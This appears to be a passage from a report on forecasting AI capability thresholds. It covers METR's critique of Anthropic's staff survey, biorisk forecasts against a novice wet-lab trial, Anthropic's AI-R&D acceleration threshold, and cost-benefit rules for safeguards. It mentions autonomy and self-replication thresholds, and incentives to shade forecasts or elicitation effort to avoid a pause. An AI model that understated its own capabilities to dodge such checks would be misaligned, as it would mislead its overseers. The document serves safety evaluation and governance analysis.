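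The options on the form matter more than the missing answer. The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all fifteen had thought the chance was 40%, they would have ticked this box, and Anthropic would have reported the same result. But a 40% chance of automating entry-level research within three months is not a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

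METR also criticised how Anthropic had framed the survey, which it thought might nudge employees towards answers that made the model look less capable. Anthropic named the safety level at stake in the survey's title and told staff in the opening lines that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

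The follow-up could introduce its own bias towards a more reassuring result, because Anthropic went back only to the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, but nobody asked them. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and none had considered the replacement likely, up to about 17% of its technical staff could still have held that view (the upper end of a 95% interval). METR treated this as a minor issue. It was more worried about whether people can judge such things at all, because its own experiments had found that software developers misjudge how much AI affects their work. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. Part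 of that range may reflect real differences between their jobs, but it doesn't suggest a shared standard.

The question may also have been too narrow. METR pointed out that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully replacing researchers, for instance if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The model came out on 5 February and METR published its review on 8 May, just after the survey question's three-month period ended. The staff's majority view was therefore probably right, but Anthropic had to decide in February, without the later evidence available to METR.

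Anthropic also expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It gave no date or number, so this forecast will be almost impossible to score.

### Virologists and the risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger and more careful exercise on biological weapons. It recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI models reached certain capabilities.

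The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. If a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about experiments that have gone wrong, the estimate rose to 1.5%. Most participants didn't expect a model to do that until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched such a team in April 2025.

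A company that had used this forecast to schedule its safeguards would have planned to finish them about five years too late.

Taken literally, the forecasts also implied that the risk was now 1.5%, because the condition had been met. But when the institute surveyed a different group some months later, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though it now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Stronger safeguards may explain part of this. In the earlier study, experts had put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. But governments had generally not passed such a law, so the more likely explanation is that people find it hard to predict how they will react to a test result.

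The experts' median risk estimate was slightly lower for a scenario in which non-experts can actually make influenza (1.25%) than for one in which a model answers virologists' questions well (1.5%), even though the first seems much more dangerous. The difference is small, and medians of answers to separate questions can be inconsistent in this way. Still, it suggests that the experts were recording a general sense of increased danger more than working through each scenario.

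Nobody can check the risk estimates themselves within a useful time. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and about 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore do little to show which estimate is closer, although one is five times the other. However, the institute can score forecasts of the intermediate steps, such as whether models help novices in a laboratory.

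### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this step directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

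The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial included o3, which had matched the virologists on the test a few months earlier. Most experts got the forecast about that test wrong, but a forecaster who had correctly predicted o3's score could still have been badly wrong about its usefulness to a novice.

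Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, and an expert who uses a model can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which novices often can't do. When participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, the models frequently suggested incorrect ones. Much laboratory skill is also physical or visual, such as keeping cells free of contamination or seeing whether they look healthy, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one. Getting good advice from a model may also take practice, although people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

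The trial gave some signs that the models helped. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, and they finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached each step except one. When they pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

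So few participants finished the core tasks that, if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and the models dated from mid-2025. The result is reassuring about how much those models helped novices with four hours of training, but it is much weaker evidence about later models or more experienced users. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst case.

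#### The forecasts for the trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute) reports what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted before they knew the result.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
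| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

At a success rate of 27%, about 21 people in the group with models would have succeeded, but only four did. The researchers who planned the trial had also overestimated success, assuming rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, which is true of the success rates. But much of the virologists' error came from underestimating how hard the tasks are, since they expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI. Their two medians imply that models would raise success by a factor of 1.3. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the three core tasks was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The ratio of two medians is a crude measure, and the superforecasters' factor of 2.0 also lies within that range. Still, the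 trial shows that virologists overestimated novices, but it doesn't show that they are worse at judging how much AI helps.

The forecasters changed their views only slightly when they learned the result. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found a larger effect, with 25% of novices succeeding with models and 5% without.

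They also predicted that 7% of novices would succeed with models if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters probably agreed so closely because they had all just seen the same result and each other's answers, so their agreement isn't evidence that they know how much better the newer models are.

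### Forecasts of coding scores and time horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has also made forecasts that can be checked soon after they are made. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from late 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

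A reader's comment below the institute's article makes this result less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The best earlier models had solved one problem each and three between them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two problems that no model had solved before. The forecast was still much too low, but each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a date that looks five years wrong may come down to three or four problems.

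In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

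The experts had in effect predicted a slowdown. The horizon would have to double about every 216 days to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by 31 December, which is slower than any of METR's January estimates. The middle estimate, a doubling every 131 days, would have given 5.8 hours, and the fastest, every 89 days, would have given almost 11 hours.

The final result was probably well above the panel's medians. By November, recent models could reportedly complete tasks of about a working week. If this refers to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about four hours at the tenfold ratio measured for Opus 4.6, or ten hours at the fourfold ratio METR expected for an earlier model. Both figures are above what the median expert and the median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted for the end of 2026. The higher figure also exceeds eight hours, which the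 median superforecaster expected by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. METR's new tasks make these comparisons inexact.

### Whether experts underestimate progress

From the coding result, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It had earlier found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The forecasts in this section support that conclusion for tests of models, but not for the trial with people:

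| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | After 2030, according to most participants | April 2025 |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Novices who complete the core laboratory tasks with models | 27% | 5.2% |
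| Novices who complete them with the internet only | 12% | 6.6% |

One possible explanation is that a test gives developers a clear target. They can train for the skills it measures, and anyone can run the newest model on it within days. Helping a person in a laboratory also depends on that person's hands-on skill, which better models don't improve. If so, test scores will probably rise faster than forecasters expect, and the practical effects will probably arrive later than they expect.

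The evidence for the second half of this claim is thin because it comes from a single trial. The last row of the table, which doesn't involve AI, shows that forecasters expected too many novices to succeed even without models, so part of their error was underestimating how hard the work is. Hong and colleagues also note that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of many kinds of treatments in social science. The overestimate in the trial may therefore be a common error in forecasting experiments.

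Even the trial's planners overestimated the difficulty of some tasks and underestimated that of others. They had expected beginners to find growing cells difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than the planners had expected.

If experts expect a test result too late, a company relying on their forecast starts work on its safeguards too late, and if they overestimate what the result means in practice, it imposes safeguards that it doesn't need yet. A single question such as "When will models be dangerous?" mixes these two errors, which may partly cancel out by luck. A panel can separate them by forecasting the test score and the effect on people in different questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for the virology test and the trial. The question about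 the score can usually be resolved within months, but the one about the effect can be resolved only if someone pays for another trial. The earlier trial took eight weeks of laboratory work and about six more months to publish.

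## Thresholds set on the speed of AI progress

Forecasts from panels and trend lines usually estimate when a model will reach some level of ability. Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for how fast AI abilities are improving. If AI systems do enough of the research behind their successors, the time between generations could shrink, leaving less time to test each one and build safeguards. Other dangerous abilities could also arrive sooner.

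### What counts as a doubled rate

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which could happen long before full replacement. For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, is a substantial cause, and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

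The new rate must be at least double the normal rate under both of its definitions: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. If Anthropic expected 12 points a year on a capability index, and its fastest observed rate without such help was 15, the new rate would have to reach 30.

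Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic's example is a baseline in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years at that pace multiply effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81, so the doubled rate is 81-fold a year. It is tempting to double the nine and say 18-fold, but growth compounds, so the right comparison uses logarithms:

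$$\frac{\ln 81}{\ln 9} = 2, \qquad \frac{\ln 18}{\ln 9} \approx 1.3.$$

A company whose effective compute grew 18-fold a year would be progressing only about 30% faster than before.

Doubled progress is different from doubled productivity, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait to run their experiments if they have the same number of chips. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 because the wording of version 3.0 could mean either.

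Anthropic revised the test again in July to address cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI research tools keep it steady. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but the threshold isn't met because progress hasn't sped up. Anthropic argues that such a trend may well continue at the same pace. Excluding this case is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect a runaway process, and the time available for building safeguards hasn't shrunk. But a company in this position depends heavily on AI for its research, and progress would accelerate if whatever was slowing it down went away. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

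### One score from many benchmarks

To measure the rate of progress over several years, a company needs a scale that covers both weak and strong models. A single benchmark doesn't work because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks, 37 of them according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

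The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that also lets exam boards compare students who sat different papers. In a common form of the model, the score $s$ of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ describes how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Not every model has to take every benchmark, as long as enough of them overlap to link the old tests to the new ones.

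A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi gives the rule of thumb that five points on Anthropic's version of the index roughly double a model's chance of success at a given task. If five points double the odds, a model scores 67% when it is five points above the benchmark's difficulty and 80% when it is ten points above.

Analysts plot the capability scores of the best models against their release dates and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, the breakpoint. They estimate acceleration by dividing the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that scores rise twice as many points a year after the breakpoint as before it. The pace of progress has doubled only if a point represents the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale, which is hard to check when few benchmarks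 are difficult enough for the newest models.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced this measurement in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It combined Epoch AI's public data with its own results, and the combined data covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. For the trend, it used only those of its own models that had set a new high, each at its strongest setting, so the trend lines are fitted to few points. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three preceding models.

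Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with one breakpoint, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with another. The later slope was therefore between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one.

The range is so wide because one model accounts for most of the bend. Suppose capability has been rising by $s$ points a year, and the newest model lands $J$ points above that trend. If the later line starts on the old trend $w$ years before that model, the ratio is

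$$r = 1 + \frac{J}{s\,w}.$$

In the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year and placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. With these figures, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 3.6 if the later line covers two months, 1.9 if it covers six months and 1.4 if it covers a year. A single good model can therefore produce a high ratio without any lasting change in speed. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the earlier trend, which is within the usual error, but it didn't enter the calculation because it was weaker than Mythos Preview.

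Anthropic tested the result by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also recalculated the index for each past release using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. It found an upward bend, but the size of the bend depended heavily on the data and method. The choice of benchmarks was the largest source of uncertainty. Todd reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index, so the bend may partly reflect what Anthropic's internal benchmarks measure.

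#### Why Anthropic judged the threshold uncrossed

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace. It had interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not given them significant help. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details were sensitive.

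It also pointed out that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview had come from earlier models, and that the new model's own effect on research would show up only in its successors. The same is true of every new model. If a company assesses each model before it has had time to affect research, the slope can never count against the model under assessment.

Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company calculated that this sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. Promising ideas still have to be tested at scale, which takes computing power. Doubling the speed of progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

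These figures imply a fairly weak connection between productivity and progress. If a productivity gain of $u$ speeds up progress by a factor of $u^{\varepsilon}$, and a gain of 40 is needed to double it, then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 40} \approx 0.19.$$

A fourfold gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic did not publish its formula.

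Staff at first credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions, but these turned out to be smaller than they had seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

Anthropic based its decision mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement rather than on the slope. The officer judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

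### The findings from July to November 2026

In July, Anthropic again found that a new model, Claude Opus 5, did not cross the threshold for acceleration caused by AI. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's effect on internal research as "in line with current trends". Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Anthropic's measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

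The word "sustained" did not rule out a shorter or smaller acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the speed-up estimate in the Opus 5.5 card was at least 1.5x. The next estimates were higher.

METR published its own findings on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They compared the rate of progress since October 2025 with that from March 2024 to October 2025. Progress on Anthropic's index was 1.9 times as fast in the later period, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure for well-defined tasks could be between 1.3 and 3.

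Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with an estimate of 1.88x. In April, the company had treated Mythos Preview as a one-time jump, but it now said a change in slope described the data better.

| Assessment | Estimated acceleration | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card | 1.86x to 4.3x, depending on the breakpoint | None given for the ratio |
| Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5x | Not reported |
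| Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7x | Not reported |
| METR | 1.9x | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Mythos 5.2 card | 1.88x | 1.62x to 2.28x |

The last two estimates both use Anthropic's index and largely the same models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The estimate also depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's results ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when it included models from other companies. The 1.4x figure deserves some weight because the policy refers to progress in AI as a whole, and part of Anthropic's speed-up may reflect its improvement relative to competitors.

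### A slope shows acceleration late

An acceleration has to last a while before it stands out from ordinary variation between models. Suppose the rate suddenly doubles from 13.6 points a year to 27.2. The gap between new models and the old trend then grows by 13.6 points a year, so it takes about five months to reach 5.8 points. Mythos Preview was that far above the old trend in April, when Anthropic couldn't tell whether the faster trend would continue.

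At the doubled rate of 81-fold a year, effective compute would grow in five months by slightly more than the entire 6x safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy. The company could pass a dangerous level of capability before it knew that progress had sped up.

In its stock-market filing, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that it has in the past not identified a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". METR's review of the August Risk Report gives a possible example. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. In its next two system cards, in September, Anthropic did not find that the threshold had been crossed.

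Outsiders learn of an acceleration even later than the company. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, argues that the speed-up is visible only when unreleased models are included. The public models alone are still consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. METR likewise explained that its estimate was higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because it had data from newer, unreleased models.

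The word "expect" in the policy is meant to deal with this delay. It let Anthropic declare the threshold met in November, before there was proof from the slope. Zinner notes that an earlier version of the filing said only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What caused the acceleration

Faster growth in a capabilities index doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI found that its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, even though AI systems did little of the research at the time. Developers were then beginning to train models to reason at length, and a new training method like this can speed up progress without automated research.

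The policy partly allows for this. Because Anthropic has to compare the new rate with the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI, a return to an earlier fast rate isn't enough to meet the threshold. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so its factor of 1.9 comes on top of most of the acceleration that Epoch AI found. But METR warned that growth during its baseline might have been unusually low, which would make the later rate look more exceptional than it was.

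METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the historical rate is 1 and the current rate is 1.9, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the rate without AI would be 1.18. The current rate is about 1.6 times that. On these central estimates, Anthropic had not yet observed a doubling relative to either the historical rate or the rate without AI, though the uncertainty is large enough that it might have.

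Readers can't check the attribution themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He repeated the company's argument that disclosure would speed up competitors, and added that this would increase the risk. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

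#### Whether current models had already crossed it

Some outsiders thought Anthropic should have declared the threshold met based on its existing models. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, after reading her colleagues' report, that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. thezvi objected to the Mythos 5.2 card, arguing that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling because the point estimate was just below 2 and 32 of the company's 100 recalculations gave 2 or more.

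The argument depends on the burden of proof. Under its older policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is. A one in three chance that the threshold has been crossed would have been enough to meet it under the old rule but isn't clearly enough under the new one.

The 32 recalculations also don't mean that the probability is 32%. In April, each recalculation used a random 80% of the benchmarks. If Anthropic did the same in November, the spread of the results shows how much they depend on the choice of benchmarks. It doesn't account for errors in choosing the breakpoint or doubts about whether AI was the cause.

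The critics still have a strong practical point, because estimates of 1.88 and 2.05 describe nearly the same situation and the measurement is too imprecise to distinguish them. By appealing to future models the next day, Anthropic avoided the question of which side of the threshold Mythos 5.2 was on.

### The companies' measures of automated research

Because the slope is a lagging indicator, companies also track how much of the research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is not an independent measurement.

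The share could rise well before progress accelerates, but it is hard to convert into a rate of progress. Suppose AI takes over a fraction $f$ of the working time and does that part $k$ times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

If AI takes over 26% of the work ($f$ = 26%), the speedup factor can't exceed 1.35, even if AI does its part instantly. To double the speed, AI would have to take over at least half. This calculation leaves out AI's help with the rest of the work, which matters a good deal at Anthropic. METR heard that research there advances mainly with AI assistance, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

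OpenAI describes its progress in terms of two systems. The first, an "automated research intern", completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built one. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The two differ mainly in judgement, because the intern doesn't choose its own problems. Neither description includes a rate of progress, so OpenAI could reach both goals without showing that AI capabilities were improving faster.

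Measures of output have similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from standard economic models that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that it considered Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

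By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these quick Slack polls as very weak evidence. With the exponent of 0.19 implied by Anthropic's April figures, a 12-fold productivity gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.6. METR's central estimates imply the same effect of AI, but both numbers are too rough for the match to mean much.

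#### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A doubled rate is most dangerous if it leads to further doublings. With the same exponent, each doubling of researchers' productivity speeds up progress by about 14%. Suppose one doubling of productivity takes six months. If each later doubling requires the same amount of progress, the next takes about 5.3 months, the one after that about 4.6, and the times keep shrinking. But if each doubling requires 14% more progress than the last, because the easy improvements are gone, each still takes six months.

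In both cases, staff at first become more productive and AI takes on a growing share of the work, so neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's milestones can distinguish them. The outcome depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find and whether computing power and data keep up.

METR looked for bottlenecks that could slow AI progress at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outside researchers can't examine the evidence most relevant to whether progress will keep accelerating.

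## How forecasts enter decisions about training and release

A company that expects a model to cross a capability threshold can test it again sooner than planned, start building safeguards, classify the model as if it had already crossed it, or delay training or release. Some of these steps are far more burdensome than others, so a forecast can justify an extra round of tests without justifying a delay.

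### A rule for acting on a probability

Let $p$ be the probability that a model will cross the threshold, $H$ the harm if it does so while the company is unprotected, and $C$ the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unneeded. A simple rule is to act if

$$pH > C.$$

The company should therefore act once the probability exceeds the break-even value, $C/H$.

Suppose a safeguard costs 20 million dollars and takes three months to build. If the company starts only after the model has crossed the capability threshold, it will be unprotected for those three months. Suppose each month causes 40 million dollars' worth of harm, or costs the company that much in holding the model back. Then $H$ is 120 million dollars. If the probability of crossing is 5%, the expected harm is 6 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the company should wait. At 30%, it is 36 million, so the company should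 start building. The break-even probability is about 17%.

Other steps have other costs, and so other break-even points:

| Step | Cost if the model doesn't cross, in dollars | Break-even probability | Worth it at 5%? | Worth it at 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test again early | 1 million | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Classify as a precaution and switch on existing safeguards | 5 million | 4% | Yes | Yes |
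| Build new safeguards | 20 million | 17% | No | Yes |
| Delay the release | 100 million | 83% | No | No |

The table assumes that each step would prevent all of the harm. This overstates the value of the extra test, because the test only helps if the company can still act on a bad result.

The second row shows why early preparation matters. Once the safeguards exist, a precautionary classification means only the expense of running them and some inconvenience to users, so a company can act on quite a small probability. A company that hasn't prepared may have no option except a delay.

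#### Why long lead times lower the bar

A safeguard that takes longer to build leaves the company unprotected for longer if it starts too late. If the harm per month is $d$ and the safeguard takes $L$ months, then $H = dL$ and the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{C}{dL}.$$

With the same costs as before:

| Time to build | Harm from starting too late, in dollars | Break-even probability | At 5% | At 30% |
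|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 million | 50% | Wait | Wait |
| 3 months | 120 million | 17% | Wait | Start |
| 7 months | 280 million | 7% | Wait | Start |
| 12 months | 480 million | 4% | Start | Start |

Slow safeguards usually cost more too, which weakens this effect. If the cost grew in proportion to the building time, the break-even probability wouldn't change. But the company can start building, check the next forecast and stop if the forecast is reassuring, so it risks only the first few months' spending.

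With a long lead time, the forecast must also cover a longer period, in which a crossing is more likely. A 5% chance every three months becomes about 19% over a year, and a 30% chance becomes 76%. A company whose safeguards take a year to build should therefore not be reassured by a low probability for the next quarter.

The hardest number to estimate is $H$. If one person thinks an unprotected model would do a billion dollars of harm and another thinks ten billion, a 20-million-dollar safeguard breaks even at a probability of 2% for the first person and 0.2% for the second. They could agree on the forecast and still disagree about whether to add the safeguard. None of the company frameworks described earlier gives a break-even probability, so when a company does nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it had a reassuring forecast or a high tolerance for risk.

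### Anthropic's estimates for Claude 3 Opus

In May 2024 Anthropic published a report on its tests of Claude 3 Opus that included actual percentages. The company then called a test result that triggered action a "yellow line", and the dangerous capability behind it a "red line". Its teams informally estimated how likely the model was to pass the yellow lines after three more months of work on elicitation, with no additional pretraining:

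- about 30% for autonomy, meaning the ability to spread and sustain itself without human help;
- about 30% for at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- 5% for cyberattack.

If the three were independent, the chance of passing at least one line would be about 53%. It could be as low as 30% if the same improvement would carry the model past several lines, and as high as 65% if the model could pass only one of them. Even a 30% chance was good reason for Anthropic to be preparing safeguards, as it was doing. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published the same month, the company described work on ASL-3, its next level of safeguards, and said that about 8% of its employees did security-related work. It acknowledged that preparing in time meant extrapolating from current evidence to future risk, and hoped eventually to predict exactly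 how much more capable its next generation of models would be in a given domain.

#### What percentage counts as crossing?

In an online discussion of the report, a critic asked whether any percentage would be high enough for Anthropic to treat the yellow line as already crossed. The policy required testing with something close to the best available elicitation, because anyone who stole the model could work on it too. The critic therefore thought it reasonable to count some of the improvement Anthropic expected, with a discount for improvements further off. The critic wanted to know the general policy and wasn't worried about Claude 3 in particular.

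An Anthropic employee who had contributed to the estimates replied that it was reasonable to continue "basically regardless" of the probability. He had several reasons:

- The yellow lines were already a buffer below the red lines, with the sixfold margin in effective compute on top.
- If the model did pass a yellow line in the next round, Anthropic would have to pause until it had safeguards or a better test. By continuing, the company risked only the disruption of a pause that it might have avoided by preparing.
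- If staff found a new elicitation technique that they expected to push the model past a line, they would repeat the tests ahead of schedule.
- The estimates were there to guide research, for instance by showing where Anthropic needed harder tests. Tying a pause to them would duplicate the yellow line and risk "some pretty nasty epistemic distortions".

Scoring forecasters on accuracy won't keep them honest when their forecasts are close to a threshold that triggers a pause. Suppose a pause begins at 30% and a forecaster believes the probability is 35%. If she reports 29% instead, her expected Brier score (the penalty for inaccurate probabilities) rises from 0.2275 to 0.2311. That difference is too small to detect, while a pause might cost the company a great deal.

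But the same pressure affects anything that can stop a release, including test results, since staff can put less effort into elicitation. In its reflections, Anthropic responded to that problem by proposing to specify the worrying test results in advance, and did not conclude that test results should have no consequences. Forecasts also still entered decisions after they were kept out of the rules in 2024. Anthropic based its decision about Claude Opus 4.6 on a staff survey that asked whether the model could "more likely than not" replace a junior researcher within three months. In effect, the company had answered the critic's question with 50%. METR's complaints about the survey concerned the kind of distortion the employee had feared.

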